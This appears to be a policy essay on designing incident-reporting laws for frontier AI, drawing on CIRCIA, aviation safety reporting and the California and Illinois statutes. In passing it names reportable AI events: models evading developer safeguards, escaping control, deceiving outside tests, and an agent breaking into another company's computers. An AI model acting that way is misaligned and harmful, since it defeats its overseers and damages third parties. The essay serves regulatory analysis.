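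Duplication was another complaint. CIRCIA exempts a company that already reports much the same information to another federal agency in about the same time, if that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. More than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in force, but the proposed rule did not identify any that would qualify for the exemption. National cyber director Sean Cairncross said in September 2026 that officials had given a lot of attention to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

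CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. It had already postponed the rule to May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). A funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security then delayed the public meetings, and CISA set a new target of September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). More than four and a half years after CIRCIA passed, private companies still did not have to report under it.

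Nobody reading the statute in 2022 could have known whether it would cover 3,000 organizations or 300,000, which supports the fear of delegated rulemaking. But the rulemaking also gave companies years to ask for a narrower rule. Opponents of delegation should therefore expect a law's coverage to be uncertain, but not necessarily to grow steadily.

Congress itself set the limits on how officials may use the reports. A regulator cannot use a report to regulate or punish the company that filed it, unless that regulator lets companies use CISA reports to meet its own requirements. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and nobody can use them as evidence in court, though a company's ordinary records of the same incident are not protected. Companies have a good reason to report on time, because CISA can subpoena a company that stays silent and pass what it learns from the subpoena to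 regulators or prosecutors.

These limits protect the company that files a report more than they protect its industry, because agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity can still use the reports when they write new rules for everyone.

### How the aviation system kept its promise

In the spring of 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots and others to report safety problems, and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, was skeptical of the program and wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential, according to an FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

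By August the FAA had agreed that NASA would do this. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system works. Each form has a strip with the reporter's identity. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing, and normally keeps no copy. It also removes details that could identify anyone in the report. The FAA promises not to seek the reports, and a federal regulation forbids it from using them for enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names included.

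A pilot who files a report can still get into trouble if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The agency may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
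- The pilot sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. One reason is that NASA cannot hand over names it has not kept. The choice of NASA also helped. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the system's director credits legislation that named NASA as the recipient instead of referring only to a third party. That wording kept the FAA from quietly moving the reports to an office it controlled.

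The waiver of penalties has less legal protection, because it is FAA policy. But pilots report voluntarily, so the FAA would probably lose many reports if it abandoned the waiver. The FAA also gives up fairly little by waiving penalties, since it can still punish deliberate violations and repeat offenders. When Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, tried to change the pilots' immunity, the aviation community objected at once and Bond settled for a compromise.

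A law on frontier AI could copy only part of this. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among many thousands, but there are so few frontier AI companies that a reader could often guess which one had an unusual incident. A compulsory system also gives officials less reason to keep their promises, because companies would still have to report if officials broke them, although the reports might become much less candid.

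The aviation system also does nothing to prevent new rules. It exists to help the FAA correct safety problems, so opponents who fear more regulation should not expect confidentiality alone to stop it.

### Incident reporting in three states

The table compares incident reporting in California and Illinois, based on summaries by the Future of Privacy Forum and Morrison Foerster and on the public records exemption described earlier.

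| Feature | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Deadline for imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public records law | Agency's yearly report contains only anonymized, combined information |
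| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can change the definitions | Legislature, with yearly advice on which models and companies to cover | Legislature, with yearly advice on the whole act from 2029 |

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as the Illinois law. All three states can let companies follow a comparable federal law instead, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires independent audits too.

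California and Illinois define incidents similarly. Both definitions cover harm from a catastrophic risk, tampering with a model that leads to serious harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that evades its developer's safeguards. In both states, a model's deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

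Under these definitions, a company might not have to tell either state about an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. A narrow list of incidents protects well against expansion, but here it could leave out the kind of event that alarmed the public in 2026.

Illinois also normally requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. From January 2027, they must file a statement of their owners, offices and contacts and pay a fee before they can develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. For now this is a register, but the legislature could turn it into a license by adding a condition, such as passing a safety test. An opponent worried about licensing has more reason to look closely at this requirement than at the 72-hour deadline.

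### A five-clause draft

Consider a simple incident-reporting law for one state:

1. A company must report if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million last year.
2. It must report any theft of a model, and any event in which a model kills or seriously injures someone, escapes the company's control or breaks into someone else's computers.
3. It must send a short description within 72 hours and update it as it learns more.
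4. The report goes to the state's emergency office, which may use it to prevent further harm.
5. The Attorney General may fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report, and the emergency office must publish a summary each year.

The table shows how each clause would be most likely to grow, and what it would cost to prevent that.

| Clause | Likeliest expansion | Device that limits it | Safety value lost |
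|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who reports | Officials gain power to include smaller companies | Fixed numbers and no rulemaking | The state misses dangerous models from smaller developers |
| 2. What they report | Courts read "escapes control" broadly | A closed list that defines each term | Near misses and new kinds of failure go unreported |
| 3. What the report contains | The office keeps adding questions to its form | A fixed list of questions | The office may not learn the cause |
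| 4. How officials use it | Regulators and plaintiffs use reports against companies | A ban on using reports for enforcement or as evidence | Injured people and regulators lose useful evidence |
| 5. Fines and summaries | The office recommends new powers for itself | A summary without recommendations | Legislators lose advice from the people who read the reports |

Clause 3 carries a risk because an agency can add questions to a form without a vote or a new rule. In November 2026, CISA released a new version of its incident form with more detailed questions about how each attack worked. Private companies use the form voluntarily for now, and Mascellino notes that CISA did not say whether it would use the form under CIRCIA. The new questions may well be useful, but if the form became mandatory, a company that had agreed to a short report would have to answer them too.

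For clause 4, the drafter could follow CIRCIA by protecting the report but not the company's ordinary records, so that injured people could still prove their case. The protection should apply only to companies that report on time. It should also last as long as the duty to report, since companies would otherwise have to keep handing over information that officials could use against them.

A later legislature could still repeal the protection and use the old reports. To guard against this, the drafter could require the office to delete companies' names after a few years, because legislators can't recover names that no longer exist. Deletion would also make it harder for the office to notice when a company keeps having the same accident.

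### Who would accept which version?

A drafter could write the law in a tight, middle or open version.

| Clause | Tight | Middle | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who reports | Both thresholds fixed | Office may lower the computing threshold but not the revenue one | Office may lower both |
| 2. What they report | Deaths, serious injuries and thefts only | The full list, plus new kinds the office adds for up to a year | Whatever the office defines as an incident |
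| 3. What the report contains | Five fixed facts | Fixed facts and follow-up questions about the cause | Whatever the office asks |
| 4. How officials use it | No publication, enforcement or use in court | No use against a company that reports on time, and names deleted after three years | Any lawful use |
| 5. Fines and summaries | Yearly totals only | Totals and recommendations to the legislature | Office may turn its recommendations into rules |

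Suppose a wary opponent, a moderate sponsor and a safety advocate all think a broad law has a 40% chance of passing later if nothing passes now. The broad law would be worth −10 to the opponent, −4 to the sponsor and 10 to the advocate. If no broad law ever passes, the tight, middle and open versions are worth 1, 2 and 2 to the opponent; 2, 4 and 5 to the sponsor; and 0.5, 2 and 3 to the advocate. The next table shows each person's expected value, accounting for the chance of a broad law later.

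| What passes | Chance of a broad law later | Opponent | Sponsor | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | −4.0 | −1.6 | 4.0 |
| Tight version | 35% | −2.9 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| Middle version | 42% | −3.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Open version | 55% | −4.6 | 0.1 | 6.9 |

The sponsor should accept any of the three versions. The opponent should reject the open one because it makes a broad law much more likely. The advocate should reject the tight one, which achieves little and may persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem. All three people should prefer the middle version to no law.

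The numbers are invented, but the opponent and the advocate could disagree considerably about the middle version's effects and still both accept it. As in the earlier example of two opposite forecasts, both should accept it if each expects the chance of a broad law to be between 25% and 50% once it passes. The opponent's forecast will depend largely on whether they trust the protections in clause 4 to last.

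SB 53 gives some evidence that a limited reporting law can win over people who opposed a stronger bill. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, notes that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks praised it after opposing SB 1047. But OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53, and opponents complained that companies would have to report the same things twice. A drafter could address that complaint by letting companies submit reports they have already filed elsewhere, which would reduce safety little if those reports contained the same facts and arrived as quickly.

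If the opponent wanted more, the sponsor could offer to freeze the questions on the form or the revenue threshold, but should be much more reluctant to shorten the list of incidents. A company can voluntarily answer follow-up questions after it reports an incident, but the office may never hear about an incident the law does not cover.
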